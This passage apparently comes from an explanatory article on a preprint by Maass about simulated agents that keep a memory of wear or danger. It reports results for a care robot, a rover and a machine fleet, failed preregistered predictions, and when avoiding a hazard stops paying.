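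The care robot does worse with a permanent record because it already has the information the record would provide. It can calculate how much wear every activity causes from its motor signals and a known table of loads, even for activities it has never tried, so it has no unknown activities to explore. Because wear only increases, the present signal already reflects the worst damage so far. The signal alone raised the share of the gentlest activity from 5% to 24%. Adding memory raised it to 44%, which Maass describes as over-protection. The robot has an output quota to meet, and the extra caution shortened its certified service by 34 months and lowered its total output by about 10%.

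**The rover gains little from memory because its wear follows directly from its load.** Using the present signal gains the rover 196 months, of which blind caution provides 181. Memory adds only about two more months. In 87% of the simulated lives, the order in which the rover's motors wear is settled in the first month and never changes, so later signals don't add information about which motor to spare.

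### How far the evidence goes

The evidence comes only from simulations in a single-author preprint. Maass registered predictions before running the tests, which makes the failures easier to see. One prediction was that the trained fleet would lose less than 15% of its machines. With the usual randomness in the policy's actions, the median loss was 38%. Without it, the median was 15.4%, and only 8 of the 18 seeds met the target. The advantage over agents without memory appeared both with and without the randomness.

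The main fleet test also gives every machine a defect, whereas only 2–9% of units in the field data ever show one. When Maass gave defects to 9% of the machines, training with the usual randomness produced no useful protection. Defective machines were lost 75% of the time with signal and memory and 76% without memory. Without the randomness, they were lost 61% of the time with signal and memory and 76% without memory. When defects are rare, PPO may have too few examples to learn from, even if a memory would help defective machines.

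Removing the memory also mattered less in the other trained agents. Among trained floor layers, 1.8% lost their trade with memory and 1.2% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. When a stricter test also removed two other inputs that summarised past signals, agents did slightly better than those with all the inputs, at 46.9 years against 46.3. Maass suggests that the smaller input made learning easier, but the result contradicts the prediction. The 4.4-year gain therefore comes from a fixed rule, and training did not reproduce the benefit of memory. That rule also uses the simpler record of felt costs, so the gain doesn't test the permanent danger trace.

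An agent has to retain what it learns about danger, but it may not need a separate danger map to do so, which makes the effect of a danger memory hard to isolate. When Maass trained the fleet by searching over policies instead of using PPO, agents without the danger memory also lost no machines. They could see their own previous action, so an agent that had moved away from the harmful work could keep repeating its last choice. Hiding the previous action didn't change the result, possibly because the damage signal depends on what the agent has just done.

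An earlier preprint also found mixed effects. In *Evolving Afferent Architectures*, Maass, Janzen and colleagues (2026) simulated a bricklayer's knee and gave the agent a memory of damaging episodes. The agent recalled the five most similar episodes and averaged the damage that had followed, giving closer matches more weight. Agents without this memory had more false alarms, but they scored 0.16 on the task at age 20 and 0.49 at age 60, while the full system averaged 0.17. Maass and colleagues concluded that the memory was "not consistently beneficial".

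Maass also found and corrected many errors in the later simulations, and acknowledges that every correction made the effect larger. To guard against bias, Maass chose the severity of knee wear by comparing the results with disability pensions among 325,549 Swedish construction workers. At that setting, 43.5% of simulated workers lost their trade, while 18.5% of the real workers received a disability pension. The two figures only had to be within a factor of four of each other, so this is a loose check.

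### If the danger could go away

A body's wear resistance and a machine's defect stay fixed for life in these simulations, so a correct warning remains true.

If the danger could end, avoidance would pay only while the chance h that it remains is high enough, as in the earlier comparison of a strike and a detour. In the incident model, the condition becomes

c < h(p⁺ − p)L

With the earlier threshold of 1.3, an agent that gives up 0.1 per step by avoiding the work should return once h falls below about 8%, and one that gives up 1 per step should return once h falls below 77%. A permanent danger trace contains no estimate of h, so the agent would need to get one elsewhere, such as from how long hazards last, as in the retest calculation.

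In the fleet, an outdated warning would do little damage because the other seven kinds of work pay almost as much. But for the same reason, a machine would gain little by returning to the work it had avoided, so the hot stove effect could keep the warning in place after a repair. The loss would become serious if the defect kept moving until every kind of work had a permanent warning, as in the earlier ten-corridor example. Maass did not test repairs or moving defects.
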